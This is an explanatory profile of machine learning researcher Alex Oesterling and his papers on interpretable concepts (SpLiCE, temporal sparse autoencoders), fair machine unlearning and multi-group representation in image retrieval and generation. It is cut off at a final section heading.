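# Alex Oesterling: Career and Research in Interpretable, Fair and Regulatable Machine Learning

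## Education, doctoral advisors and current position

Alex Oesterling is a machine learning researcher at Harvard University. Oesterling's doctoral research examines how people can find out what a model has learned, whether it treats groups fairly, and whether it complies with rules set by others. Harvard professors Flavio Calmon and Himabindu Lakkaraju have advised this work. Oesterling previously studied engineering at Duke University and has also done research at Apple. Nearly all of Oesterling's papers have several authors, who share responsibility for the views in them.

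A handful of terms recur in this research. Interpretability is the study of how to describe a model's internal workings in terms people can understand and check. Much of it starts from embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent images, words or texts. People can't make sense of these numbers directly, so researchers try to translate them into concepts, which are human-readable properties, such as "beach" or "mention of a weapon", that can explain a representation or a decision. Group fairness requires that a model's errors or outcomes not differ too much between groups of people. Regulatable machine learning lets people specify legal or policy requirements and check that a system meets them. A reward model scores outputs as a stand-in for human preference, and developers use its scores to steer language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

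### Duke University

Oesterling graduated from Duke in May 2022, almost certainly with a Bachelor of Science in Engineering. That was the only bachelor's degree in the Pratt School of Engineering's tally for the year, although the school did not print degrees beside names. The school's *Duke Engineering Celebrates the Class of 2022* (2022) lists "Alexander Xinliang Oesterling" as joint winner of the George Sherrerd III Memorial Award, which the electrical and computer engineering faculty give each year to the senior with the highest scholastic achievement who has also done significant service to the school and the university. Oesterling was also one of 21 Pratt Research Fellows in the class.

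The research papers use the shorter name. The page *Alexander X. Oesterling* in an online computer science bibliography connects the two names by listing the Duke and Harvard papers under a single ORCID, an identifier that distinguishes researchers with the same name. Such bibliographies sometimes merge two people, but here the middle initial, the university and the dates all fit. The oldest entry is a 2020 article on detecting motion in a room with a dynamic metasurface antenna, which is closer to electrical engineering than any of the later entries.

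One of Oesterling's Duke projects was not published until 2024. In *Integrated Single-cell Multiomic Analysis of HIV Latency Reversal Reveals Novel Regulators*, Ashokkumar, Mei and colleagues (2024) studied about 125,000 immune cells carrying dormant HIV. They treated the cells with drugs meant to reactivate the virus, measured gene activity in each cell, and trained a model that predicted reactivation with 75–79% accuracy. The paper still lists Oesterling under Duke's computer science department, along with Cynthia Rudin, a professor known for her work on interpretable models.

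Rudin was also the last-named author of Oesterling's first machine learning paper, *Multitask Learning for Citation Purpose Classification* (Oesterling, Ghosal and colleagues, June 2021). It describes the team's entry to a competition on identifying why scientists cite one another's work. Given a sentence containing a citation, a program had to choose one of six purposes, such as providing background or identifying work that the new paper extends. The organisers supplied 3,000 hand-labelled examples. Five of the seven authors, including Oesterling, share equal credit.

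The team's full model combined a neural network that processed the sentence as a sequence of words, word-frequency scores, and features the team had devised by hand, such as how far into the article the citation falls. The team also trained the network to predict whether a sentence contains a citation and which section of a paper it comes from, two side tasks for which data were easier to get. The word "multitask" in the title refers to this training.

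The team finished third with the neural network alone, which scored 0.263 on the hidden half of the test data. The measure averages over the six purposes and has a maximum of 1. The combined model scored 0.281, higher than the winning entry's 0.270, but the team had not put it forward because it did worse on the public half. The combined model's score fell to 0.155 without the neural network and to 0.226 without the hand-made features.

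The team attributes these low scores to the competition's test papers having no authors in common with the training papers. When the team let authors and papers overlap between its own training and validation data, a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Without the overlap, the same kind of classifier scored between 0.29 and 0.65, depending on the purpose, because most of its earlier performance had come from recognising who was writing.

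### When a better model is worse for some people

The second 2021 paper is closer to Oesterling's later work. In *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility*, Bertran, Martinez and colleagues (2021) studied how particular groups of people are affected when a developer replaces a model with a newer version. Martin Bertran and Natalia Martinez led the paper as equal contributors. Oesterling was the third author, and Guillermo Sapiro, also at Duke, was the fourth.

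Developers retrain their models as new data arrive, and the new version is usually better on average. It can still get cases wrong that the old one got right. The negative flip rate measures how often this happens:

negative flip rate = probability that the old model is right and the new model is wrong

The average can hide this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model serves 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, and the developer then retrains it on extra data only from group A.

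| | Old model correct | New model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (900 people) | 720 (80%) | 792 (88%) |
| Group B (100 people) | 90 (90%) | 75 (75%) |
| Everyone | 810 (81%) | 867 (86.7%) |

Overall accuracy rises by almost six points, while group B's falls by fifteen. At least 15 people in group B who used to get a correct answer now get a wrong one. There may be more of these flips, because the new model may have fixed some of the old one's ten mistakes in group B, and each fix implies one more flip among the other ninety people. If it fixed all ten, there were 25 flips. Bertran and colleagues prove that the flip rate can never exceed the old model's accuracy or the new model's error rate, whichever is smaller. For group B those figures are 90% and 25%. Lowering a group's error rate therefore also limits its flips but does not eliminate them, since a group's accuracy can stay the same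 through an update while the errors move from one set of people to another.

The remedy depends on what the developer trains the model to minimise. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, and a large group dominates that average. Minimax training instead minimises the loss of the worst-off group. Unlike both of these methods, the paper's two proposals take the old model into account.

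The first, the sample-referenced model, compares old and new losses on every training example and puts more weight on the examples where the new model is doing worse. With only two possible answers this is exactly the right target, since a correct answer cannot flip if the new loss on that case is no higher than the old. The second, the group-referenced model, makes the comparison on group averages. Write L(g, new) and L(g, old) for the average loss of each model on group g. Training then looks for the new model that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

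the largest value, over all allowed weights q, of the sum over groups of q(g) × [L(g, new) − L(g, old)]

The weights add up to one, and none may fall below a set minimum. In effect, an adversary keeps moving weight towards the group that gained least or lost most from the update, so that group counts more in the next round of training.

To test this, the researchers trained a first model on 40% of a set of training images. They then added all the remaining images of one group, trained a successor, and repeated this for each group in turn. One of their three datasets was CelebA, a collection of face images in which the model had to identify blond hair. The groups were blond and non-blond men and women. Starting from a minimax model, ordinary retraining lowered the worst-hit group's accuracy by an average of 48.3 points, compared with 1.7 points for the group-referenced method.

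That gap somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. A developer who kept minimax training would have avoided much of the loss, since retraining with plain minimax lost 3.4 points on the same test. On Waterbirds, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds, plain minimax lost less than the new method, 2.7 points against 3.8. The authors say the group-referenced method does the least harm to accuracy, which is true of most of their comparisons but not all. The sample-referenced method did little better than ordinary retraining, losing 41.1 points on CelebA. According to the authors, preventing flips on individual training images does not carry over well to images the model has never seen.

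### Harvard University

Oesterling moved to Harvard after graduating in 2022 and had published with both advisors by 2024. A National Science Foundation fellowship has supported Oesterling's graduate research.

The two advisors approach trustworthy AI differently. Calmon is an electrical engineer who works on information theory, the mathematics of how much one can learn from a signal or a set of data. According to Harvard's *Flavio P. Calmon* page, Calmon earned a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then held a "social good" fellowship at IBM Research. Calmon's group announced on Harvard's *News* page that Calmon became the Thomas D. Cabot Associate Professor of Electrical Engineering in January 2025. On Harvard's *Research* page, the group says it proves theorems and builds algorithms from them, arguing that solutions with a theory behind them can "massively outperform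 trial-and-error heuristics".

Lakkaraju has a doctorate in computer science from Stanford and appointments in Harvard's business school and computer science department. Lakkaraju's research starts from the people who have to use or govern a model. Lakkaraju calls the field "trustworthy and regulatable AI" and lists among its questions how to build models that are both accurate and interpretable enough to help someone make a decision. Lakkaraju is particularly interested in the gap between AI research and regulation, and helped organise the first workshop on regulatable machine learning, at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. Lakkaraju also has an earlier link to Duke, having written several papers with Rudin in 2016 and 2017 on interpretable rules for medical treatment and bail decisions.

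Oesterling's most frequent collaborator among the students is Usha Bhalla. Lakkaraju's publication list has two papers by the pair. Bhalla is first author on SpLiCE, a 2024 method for describing embeddings with human-readable concepts, and Oesterling is first author on recommendations for putting the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights into practice. They also worked together on Temporal Sparse Autoencoders, a later method for finding concepts inside language models.

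Some of Oesterling's other co-authors built on their own earlier research. Suraj Srinivas, a co-author of SpLiCE, had published with Bhalla and Lakkaraju in 2023 on explanations whose accuracy a user can verify. Jiaqi Ma joined Oesterling and both advisors on a 2024 paper about deleting people's data from a trained model without making the model less fair. A year earlier, Ma and Lakkaraju had written with Satyapriya Krishna about the tension between two legal ideas, the right to an explanation and the right to be forgotten. The deletion paper continues the work on the right to be forgotten. Claudio Mayrink Verdun and Hadi Khalaf are co-authors of the later work on reward models.

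### Apple and the position in 2026

Oesterling was still affiliated with Harvard as of May 2026, according to the title page of Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. The six other authors all list Apple as their employer, and a footnote to Oesterling's name reads "Work done at Apple". The footnote gives no dates or job title, so it doesn't show whether this was an internship or some other arrangement. The paper introduces Annotator Policy Models, which infer from a person's past labels the rule that person applies when judging whether an AI output is safe.

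Like Oesterling, Lucas Monteiro Paes, another of Calmon's doctoral students, has a connection to Apple. Monteiro Paes became an Apple Scholar in March 2024 and defended a thesis in May 2025. Calmon's group announced the defense on Harvard's site and said Monteiro Paes would join Apple in June.

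## Explaining embeddings with human-readable concepts

Oesterling's two main methods with Bhalla are SpLiCE, which describes images using a fixed vocabulary of words, and Temporal Sparse Autoencoders (ICLR 2026), which learn their concepts from a language model's internal activations.

### CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text. Both produce embeddings with the same number of dimensions, so a picture and a sentence become points in one space. OpenAI trained the pair on captioned images, pulling each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 in opposite directions.

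Embedding pictures and text in a shared space lets people sort pictures without training a classifier, a method called zero-shot classification. For example, a user can embed the sentences "A photo of a dog" and "A photo of a cat" and pick whichever lies closer to the picture. This doesn't explain the choice to the user, because no single number in the embedding stands for fur or grass.

### How SpLiCE works

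CLIP represents images and text in a shared space, so words can be used to describe an image's embedding. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) used this in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* to rewrite an image embedding as a short weighted list of words. The method needs no training. Bhalla and Oesterling contributed equally and decided the order of their names with a coin flip.

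The vocabulary comes from the captions in LAION-400m, a large public collection of web images. It contains the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, excluding sexual content and near-duplicates. Because the words come from captions, the list does not depend on any one task or on an expert's idea of what matters.

CLIP places images in one narrow region of its embedding space and text in another. Two random photographs have an average similarity of around 0.3, and so do two random captions, but a photograph and a caption average about zero. As a result, no sum of word embeddings could match an image embedding. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image embedding from every image and the average concept embedding from every concept, then rescales everything to length 1. To check whether the subtraction removed anything useful, the researchers decomposed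 the average image embedding and got "flickr", "posed", "pics" and "angle view", which could describe almost any photograph.

The last step is the fit. Call the adjusted image embedding z, and let C be a table with one adjusted concept embedding per column. SpLiCE looks for weights w, one per concept and none of them negative, that make this quantity as small as possible:

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ × (sum of the weights)

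The first term measures how far the weighted mix of concepts is from the image's embedding. The second penalizes the total weight, so the weights of concepts that contribute little drop to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at around 0.2 to 0.3, most images had between 5 and 20 concepts with nonzero weights.

Take an invented picture of a dog on a beach and a vocabulary of only four concepts, all at right angles to one another. In that special case each weight is the image's similarity to the concept minus λ, or zero if the result is negative. With λ at 0.2:

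| Concept | Similarity to the image | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| beach | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| dog | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| frisbee | 0.10 | 0 |
| snow | −0.30 | 0 |

The method describes the picture as "beach 0.60, dog 0.31", a mix that still has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the original embedding. It leaves out the frisbee, whose contribution was too small to justify including it. Snow would have received a weight of −0.10 if the method allowed negative weights. Real concepts overlap, so a solver must divide the weight between similar ones such as "dog" and "puppy".

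The method does not allow negative weights because most concepts have no opposite; it is hard to say what "minus tiger" would mean. Even true antonyms are not opposites in CLIP's embedding space. Across 71 antonym pairs, the average similarity was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after it, whereas opposite embeddings would have a similarity of −1.

This approach assumes that CLIP roughly adds concepts together. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two pictures in opposite corners of a blank canvas and rebuilding the combined image's embedding as a weighted sum of the two separate ones. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average. The rebuilt embedding had a similarity of 0.76 with the real one, so addition captures much of CLIP's behaviour but not all of it.

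Oesterling and Bhalla also co-wrote *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2024), which looked for linear structure in image generators. It compared four kinds of generator by fitting linear maps from one model's internal representation to another's. Maps between models that performed well preserved most of the visual information.

### What SpLiCE keeps, and what people can do with it

With 20 to 35 concepts per image, zero-shot accuracy stayed at 96% on STL10 and fell from 67% to 66% on the SUN397 scene dataset. It fell from 90% to 86% on Caltech101 and from 92% to 83% on VOC2007, larger declines than the "minor drop" the authors describe. ImageNet was harder because many of its classes are species and breeds, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words cannot describe. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably.

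The rebuilt embeddings were much less faithful than these accuracies suggest. They were often no closer to the originals, by cosine similarity, than embeddings rebuilt from a vocabulary of random vectors. The paper suggests that CLIP also encodes non-semantic "noise", which SpLiCE leaves out by design. That would explain why classification accuracy holds up, but the experiments do not identify what is missing. The paper gives lighting and camera orientation as examples of non-semantic variation, yet SpLiCE's own lists include "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw". An auditor therefore can't rule out troubling content in an embedding just because its SpLiCE list shows none.

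A concept that does appear is more informative, because people can check it against the images. In CIFAR100, a widely used set of small images, the top ten concepts averaged over the "woman" class included "bra" and "swimwear". For "man", the only clothing concepts in the top fifty were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Oesterling and his colleagues then looked at the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed them in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. A classifier trained on these images could learn to treat swimwear as a sign of being a woman, a shortcut known as a spurious correlation. "Doll" was among the top concepts for ImageNet's kimono pictures, but all of them showed real people, so the fault seemed to lie with CLIP or its training captions.

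A user can also edit a model by setting a concept's weight to zero. On the CelebA face images, removing "glasses" and "eyewear" cut zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender went from 97% to 96%. A second test used Waterbirds, the bird dataset from Oesterling's 2021 work on model updates. A classifier trained on it tends to rely on the background. Removing concepts such as "forest" and "bamboo" raised accuracy on water birds pictured on land from 48% to 60% and lowered accuracy on land birds by one point.

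In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) treat SpLiCE as one of a family of concept methods that do not allow negative weights. In each method, the points that can be reached by adding concept directions with non-negative weights form a cone, and the methods differ mainly in how they choose the directions. Concept bottleneck models get them from human supervision, sparse autoencoders learn them from data, and SpLiCE takes them ready-made from CLIP's text encoder. Rocchi and colleagues class SpLiCE as an interpretation tool whose weights are not used to train a classifier, although the SpLiCE paper reports simple classifiers trained on them.

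A fixed vocabulary is useful because every concept in it already has a name, but it can't reveal concepts missing from the list, and it needs a text encoder that shares the model's embedding space. Researchers have mostly used learned concepts to study the internals of language models.

### Sparse autoencoders and their shallow features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a few active features from a large learned set. Its encoder computes a strength for each feature, a rule switches off all but the strongest, and its decoder approximately rebuilds the activation from those that remain. Oesterling's experiments used about 16,000 features, with about 20 active per token. Researchers or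 another language model then name the features based on the texts that activate them.

The names of SAE features are often disappointing. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) give the example of a feature for "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences". They found dozens more features for the word "the" in one public SAE. They think this more likely reflects a flaw in the method than a lack of richer concepts in language models. Ordinary SAEs treat each token independently during training, although the topic of a text usually lasts for many tokens.

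### Temporal Sparse Autoencoders

The proposed remedy, the T-SAE, first divides the features. A fifth of them are "high-level" and should carry meaning and context, while the rest are "low-level" and should carry grammar and word choice. The reconstruction loss has two parts:

‖x − rebuilt from high-level features only‖² + ‖x − rebuilt from all features‖²

Here x is the activation. The first part forces the high-level features to reconstruct as much of x as they can on their own, leaving the low-level features to reconstruct the rest. This part comes from an existing design, the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls.

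The new part is a contrastive loss on the high-level features. Training uses pairs of adjacent tokens from many different texts. For each token, the loss asks how well its high-level features pick out its own predecessor from among the predecessors in all the texts:

−log [ exp(similarity to own predecessor) ÷ sum of exp(similarity to each text's predecessor) ]

The authors average this over the batch, add the same quantity computed from the predecessors' side, and add the result to the reconstruction loss.

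Suppose that a batch has just two texts. One, about photosynthesis, supplies the tokens "leaf" and "the". The other, about a trial, supplies "the" and "judge". With invented similarities, three kinds of high-level feature would score as follows:

| What the features respond to | Similarity within a text | Similarity across texts | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Nothing (the same for every token) | 1 | 1 | 1.39 |
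| Part of speech | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.34 |

Features for part of speech do worst, because they match "the" with "the" and "leaf" with "judge" across the two texts. The middle row shows why the comparison with other texts matters, because a loss that rewarded only similarity between neighbours would not penalise features that never change.

The authors trained T-SAEs on one layer each of two small language models, Pythia-160m and Google's Gemma2-2b. They compared them with Matryoshka SAEs and with BatchTopK SAEs, a standard type without the split. These are the results for Gemma2-2b:

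| | T-SAE | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Features that ever activate | 78% | 76% | 66% |
| Jumpiness, all features | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Jumpiness, high-level features | 0.10 | 0.15 | – |
| Jumpiness, low-level features | 0.15 | 0.12 | – |
| Score for automatic explanations | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The paper's smoothness measure, jumpiness, takes each feature's largest jump from one token to the next, relative to the change in the activation. Lower values mean smoother features. Overall, the T-SAE is no smoother than BatchTopK, but the new loss sorts the features into a steady group and a jumpy one. Reconstruction is barely worse on either model. On Pythia, the T-SAE explains 0.94 of the variance, compared with 0.95 for both baselines.

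The equal explanation scores are weak evidence either way, because another language model writes and grades the explanations, a process that Bhalla and colleagues call highly noisy. Rocchi and colleagues cite evidence that even random dictionaries can score about as well. Bhalla and colleagues also tested for "absorption", in which a narrow feature takes over part of a broader one. They write that the T-SAE has fewer split features than the Matryoshka SAE, but their table shows slightly more, 2.19 against 1.96, a difference well within the spread of the results.

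The main evidence about content comes from probes, simple classifiers trained on the features. On exam questions, the probes predicted each token's subject area, the question it came from, and its part of speech. T-SAEs clearly beat both baselines on subject area and question, and did only slightly worse on part of speech. The pattern also held on Wikipedia and web text.

### Using T-SAEs on safety data

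The authors then applied the Gemma2-2b T-SAE to a dataset from Anthropic in which people compared two chatbot replies and chose the less harmful one. They looked for features that were more active in the rejected replies. Some were unsurprising, such as "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions". Others, such as "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases", seemed unrelated to harm.

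These tracked length. Rejected replies averaged 49.2 tokens and chosen ones 37.8. Often one reply complied with a harmful request at length while the other was a short, irrelevant sentence, and people preferred the irrelevant one. A model trained on these choices could learn to treat short, evasive replies as safe. The Matryoshka SAE instead highlighted features such as "specific bicycle components". The T-SAE's top fifteen features also contained some noise, including "phone numbers" and "the word the".

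The second application was steering, which means turning a feature up while the model writes. Across 30 features, T-SAEs gave a better trade-off between getting the concept into the text and keeping the text coherent. With a feature for medical case reports turned up very high, the T-SAE version still produced a plausible case report, while the Matryoshka version produced repeated digits. The comparison is rough because the features do not match exactly. For example, Bhalla and colleagues list "words related to Colorado or colon" beside a feature for Ohio from a public SAE.

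### Does meaning change slowly?

T-SAEs rest on the assumption that high-level content stays nearly constant within a text. The authors' ablations, in which they changed one part of the method at a time, bear on this. The figures are changes in probe accuracy on Pythia-160m, in percentage points:

| Change to the T-SAE | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair each token with a random one from the previous 24 | −2 | +11 | −10 |
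| Reward similarity between neighbours, without contrast | −7 | −10 | +1 |
| Make half the features high-level | +2 | +9 | −8 |
| Make a tenth of the features high-level | −1 | +1 | +1 |

If a topic lasts, training the high-level features with a token from twenty places back should work about as well as using the one just before, and for subject area it does. The variant in the second row, labelled "No Contrastive", still rewards similar neighbours but omits the comparison with other texts. Its losses show that this comparison contributes to the results.

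However, these tests can't show whether a T-SAE captures changes in meaning within a sentence, such as at the word "not" or at the end of a joke. Every token in an exam question has the same subject and question labels, so features that stay constant do well on the probes, and the training encourages such features.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) independently supports the complaint about ordinary SAEs. It found that in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. The paper also separated activations into slow-changing and fast-changing parts. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, ordinary SAE features scored about 0.54 with the fast part and 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow part.

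A steady topic doesn't fully describe their other findings. The number of dimensions needed to describe an activation grows as a text goes on, so context accumulates. In stories, the slow part changes little within an event and shifts when the next one begins. Lubana and colleagues also found that clustering ordinary SAE features suggested the wrong reading of sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" first looks like a noun but is the verb.

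Lubana and colleagues' own method predicts as much of each activation as it can from the earlier tokens and gives only the remainder to an SAE. The predicted part grouped the words of such sentences correctly and scored 0.75 with the slow part of the activations. A T-SAE instead uses neighbouring tokens only during training and afterwards encodes each token separately. The 2025 experiments compare the predictive method with ordinary SAEs but not with T-SAEs, so they do not show whether it is better than a T-SAE. Lubana and colleagues renamed their method "Temporal SAE" for the 2026 conference version, which makes it easy to confuse with the T-SAE.

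Whether the assumption holds may also depend on the layer. Lubana and colleagues got their clearest results from middle layers. About four-fifths of the way through Llama, the new information in each token began to outweigh the predictable part, perhaps because those layers help produce the next-word prediction. They suggest that ordinary SAEs may work well enough in those later layers.

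## Fairness measures, data deletion and AI regulation

Oesterling starts much of his fairness research from a legal or policy requirement and works out how a model could meet it. His earliest such work at Harvard concerns the right to be forgotten.

### Deleting data without making a model less fair

Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the European Union can ask an organisation to delete their personal data. Removing a record from a database is easy, but a model trained on that record may still reflect it. Retraining the model without the record would solve this, but few organisations could afford to do so for every request. Machine unlearning instead updates the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data.

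In *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2023), Oesterling, Ma and colleagues pointed out that deleting data can also make a model less fair. If many deletion requests come from one group, the model has less data about that group and may serve it worse. The group's remaining members then have more reason to leave. The paper appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2024.

Developers can make a model fairer by adding a penalty to the loss it minimises in training. The paper uses this loss:

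prediction error + penalty on large parameters + γ × (fairness gap)²

The fairness gap compares the scores of people in group A with those of people in group B who had the same true outcome, averaged over all pairs. The number γ sets the weight given to the gap.

Most earlier unlearning methods cannot handle such a penalty because they require a loss with a separate term for each person, so that deleting someone means subtracting one term. The penalty compares each person in group A with everyone in group B who had the same outcome, so one deletion changes many comparisons.

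The proposed update uses the fact that training stops where the loss is flat. Taking a person out tilts the loss, so the old parameters are no longer at the bottom. The authors calculate the new slope, including all of that person's comparisons, and take a single step, known as a Newton step:

new parameters = old parameters − (curvature)⁻¹ × slope of the loss on the remaining data

If the loss were quadratic, this step would produce the retrained model. The two penalties are quadratic, so any error comes from the prediction term.

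A small error could still carry traces of the deleted record. The authors therefore add random noise to the training loss, which makes the outcome of training slightly unpredictable. They prove that, for any set of possible models:

P(unlearning gives a model in the set) ≤ e^ε × P(retraining gives a model in the set) + δ

The same holds with unlearning and retraining swapped. When ε is 0.1, the two probabilities differ by at most about 10.5%, apart from the tiny allowance δ. Adding more noise lowers ε but also lowers accuracy.

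A second theorem concerns equalised odds, which requires a model to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in both groups. The theorem limits how much further the unlearned model can depart from equalised odds than the retrained model does, and this limit shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. The guarantee is only relative to the retrained model, so if losing many records from one group makes that model less fair, the unlearned model will be less fair too.

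The guarantee is also weakest for small groups. The bound contains the term 8(n − 1)/n_a², where n is the number of records and n_a is the size of the group losing a member. With 10,000 records, that term is about 0.003 for a group of 5,000 and about 8 for a group of 100.

Oesterling and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on three datasets. COMPAS concerns whether criminal defendants reoffend, Adult concerns income, and HSLS is a survey of high school students and their parents. Race defined the groups. In the paper's plots, fair unlearning stayed close to fair retraining and had smaller gaps in equalised odds than unlearning methods without the penalty. Accuracy after deleting a random 20% of the training data was as follows:

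| | COMPAS | Adult | HSLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the fairness penalty | 65.4% | 81.7% | 72.4% |
| Retrained with the fairness penalty | 64.2% | 81.9% | 71.3% |
| Fair unlearning | 64.2% | 81.9% | 71.3% |

Fairness therefore led to a loss of about one point on two datasets and no loss on the third. With 5% of the data deleted, the update took 8.8 seconds on Adult, compared with 36.8 seconds for retraining. On HSLS, the update took 6.0 seconds and retraining took 15.0.

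Deleting minority records did not always widen the gap. On the Adult dataset, it made the ordinary methods fairer, perhaps because the deleted records were outliers, but the new method still had the smaller gap. The minority makes up only 10% of that dataset, and results for the fair methods became erratic when deletions reached 10% of the data. The fair methods also sometimes had a larger difference in accuracy between groups, which the penalty does not target.

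The experiments do not test whether deleted data can be recovered, so the claim that the data are gone rests on the theorem. The theorem covers linear models, although the authors note that developers can put a linear layer that supports data deletion on top of a neural network trained with privacy protections.

### Multi-Group Proportional Representation

The deletion method compares two groups, but everyone belongs to several. A system can treat women fairly overall, and older people fairly overall, while neglecting older women. Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in image search in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*. They cite a 2015 finding by Matthew Kay and colleagues that women made up 10% of Google's top 100 image results for "CEO" but 28% of chief executives in the United States.

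Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search returns 100 photographs:

| | Younger | Older | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Men | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If the population has equal numbers of younger men, older men, younger women and older women, the results pass separate checks on gender and age even though older women make up 5% of them instead of 25%.

Multi-Group Proportional Representation (MPR) measures the worst such discrepancy:

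MPR = the largest value, over all statistics c in a chosen set C, of | average of c over the results − average of c over the reference population |

A statistic assigns a number to each image, for instance 1 if it shows a woman and −1 if it does not. In the example:

| Statistic | Average in results | Average in reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Older person | 0 | 0 | 0 |
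| Older woman | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Younger woman or older man | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

MPR is 0 if C contains only the first two statistics, but 0.8 if C contains every yes-or-no rule based on gender and age. So the choice of C determines which imbalances MPR can detect.

Counting every combination of attributes separately quickly becomes impractical, because 20 yes-or-no attributes produce over a million combinations and a results page may have 50 images. Richer sets of statistics also need more reference data. For rules with a VC dimension (a standard measure of complexity) of 10 and an error of at most 0.1, the paper's deliberately cautious bound requires more than 32,000 reference images.

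The paper's retrieval algorithm, MOPR, balances the results while keeping them relevant:

1. Select the images most similar to the query.
2. Find the statistic with the largest gap.
3. If that gap is within a limit ρ, stop. Otherwise, require that statistic to stay within the limit, and select again under all the requirements so far.

In the example, the second step would find "younger woman or older man", and the next selection would have to bring that group's share down towards half. Finding the worst statistic is an ordinary regression problem, in which the computer looks for a pattern that separates the results from the reference images. To speed up selection, the algorithm can choose fractions of an image and round them at the end. The authors say this works well for moderate limits but can fail when ρ is very small.

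They tested MOPR on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, using ten occupation queries that each returned 50 results. The reference had equal numbers of men and women in each of five equally sized racial categories, so each of the ten combinations should make up 10% of the results. MMR is an earlier method that balances relevance and variety.

| | Women | Smallest combination | Largest combination |
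|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search | 32.2% | 1.4% | 21.2% |
| MMR | 35.4% | 2.6% | 28.8% |
| MOPR | 50.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |

Oesterling and colleagues write that MOPR "can exactly achieve our equal representation goals". It did so for gender and race taken separately in every query, but the combinations still ranged from 7% for Asian women to 13% for Asian men. This is probably because the main experiments use linear statistics, which add separate contributions from gender and race and so miss an imbalance that exists only in the combination. Linear statistics would also give 0 in the invented example. The paper's additional tests use decision trees and small neural networks, which can represent combinations.

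In every case observed, MOPR gave better representation than competing methods for the same similarity to the query. MPR fell almost to zero on UTKFace, but gaps remained on CelebA and on a dataset of occupations. Some of the demographic labels in those two datasets were guesses from classifiers trained for the study, which may explain the difference.

### From search results to generated images

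*Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) applied the measure to systems that generate images from written prompts. Google's Gemini had recently caused controversy by producing racially diverse images of German soldiers from 1943. Equal representation is the wrong target for that prompt, and MPR allows a different reference for each prompt.

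The researchers generated 1,000 images per prompt with three versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, and used classifiers to guess gender, age and race. With a racially balanced reference, version 2.1 scored 0.48 on "terrorist" when each rule could use one attribute and 0.79 when it could use three. The rule behind the higher score involved the labels "male", "Indian" and "Middle Eastern". Users can read such rules to see which groups are responsible for a high score.

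In one test, Jung and colleagues used the prompt "A photo of a computer programmer for the ENIAC", an early electronic computer that six women programmed. They took the top 100 Google Images results as the historical reference. FairDiffusion, a method that balances gender, scored 0.03 against an equal split and 0.32 against the Google results. The Google results must have included a fair number of men, although Jung and colleagues describe them as women only. An even split differs from an all-women reference by 50 percentage points, so the score would otherwise have been at least 0.5.

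The team also retrained a generator to lower its MPR. Correcting only the worst statistic at each step did not work well, because the model could improve on gender, turn to race and lose its progress on gender. The method therefore stores earlier statistics and images and penalises all the stored gaps together, much as MOPR accumulates requirements. A further penalty keeps the new images close to what the original model would have drawn. These are average scores across occupations such as nurse and taxi driver:

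| | MPR, gender | MPR, gender, age and race | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.18 | 1.89 | 0.31 |
| FairDiffusion | 0.27 | 1.32 | 0.31 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Fine-tuning on MPR | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Lower MPR is better, and these values appear to be on a larger scale than the scores for "terrorist". Most of FairDiffusion's improvement disappears once age and race are included, which is the same problem as in the invented search results. ITI-GEN, which does consider combinations, comes much closer. The new method has an advantage in this comparison because it is trained to minimise the score in the table.

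### Choosing the reference population

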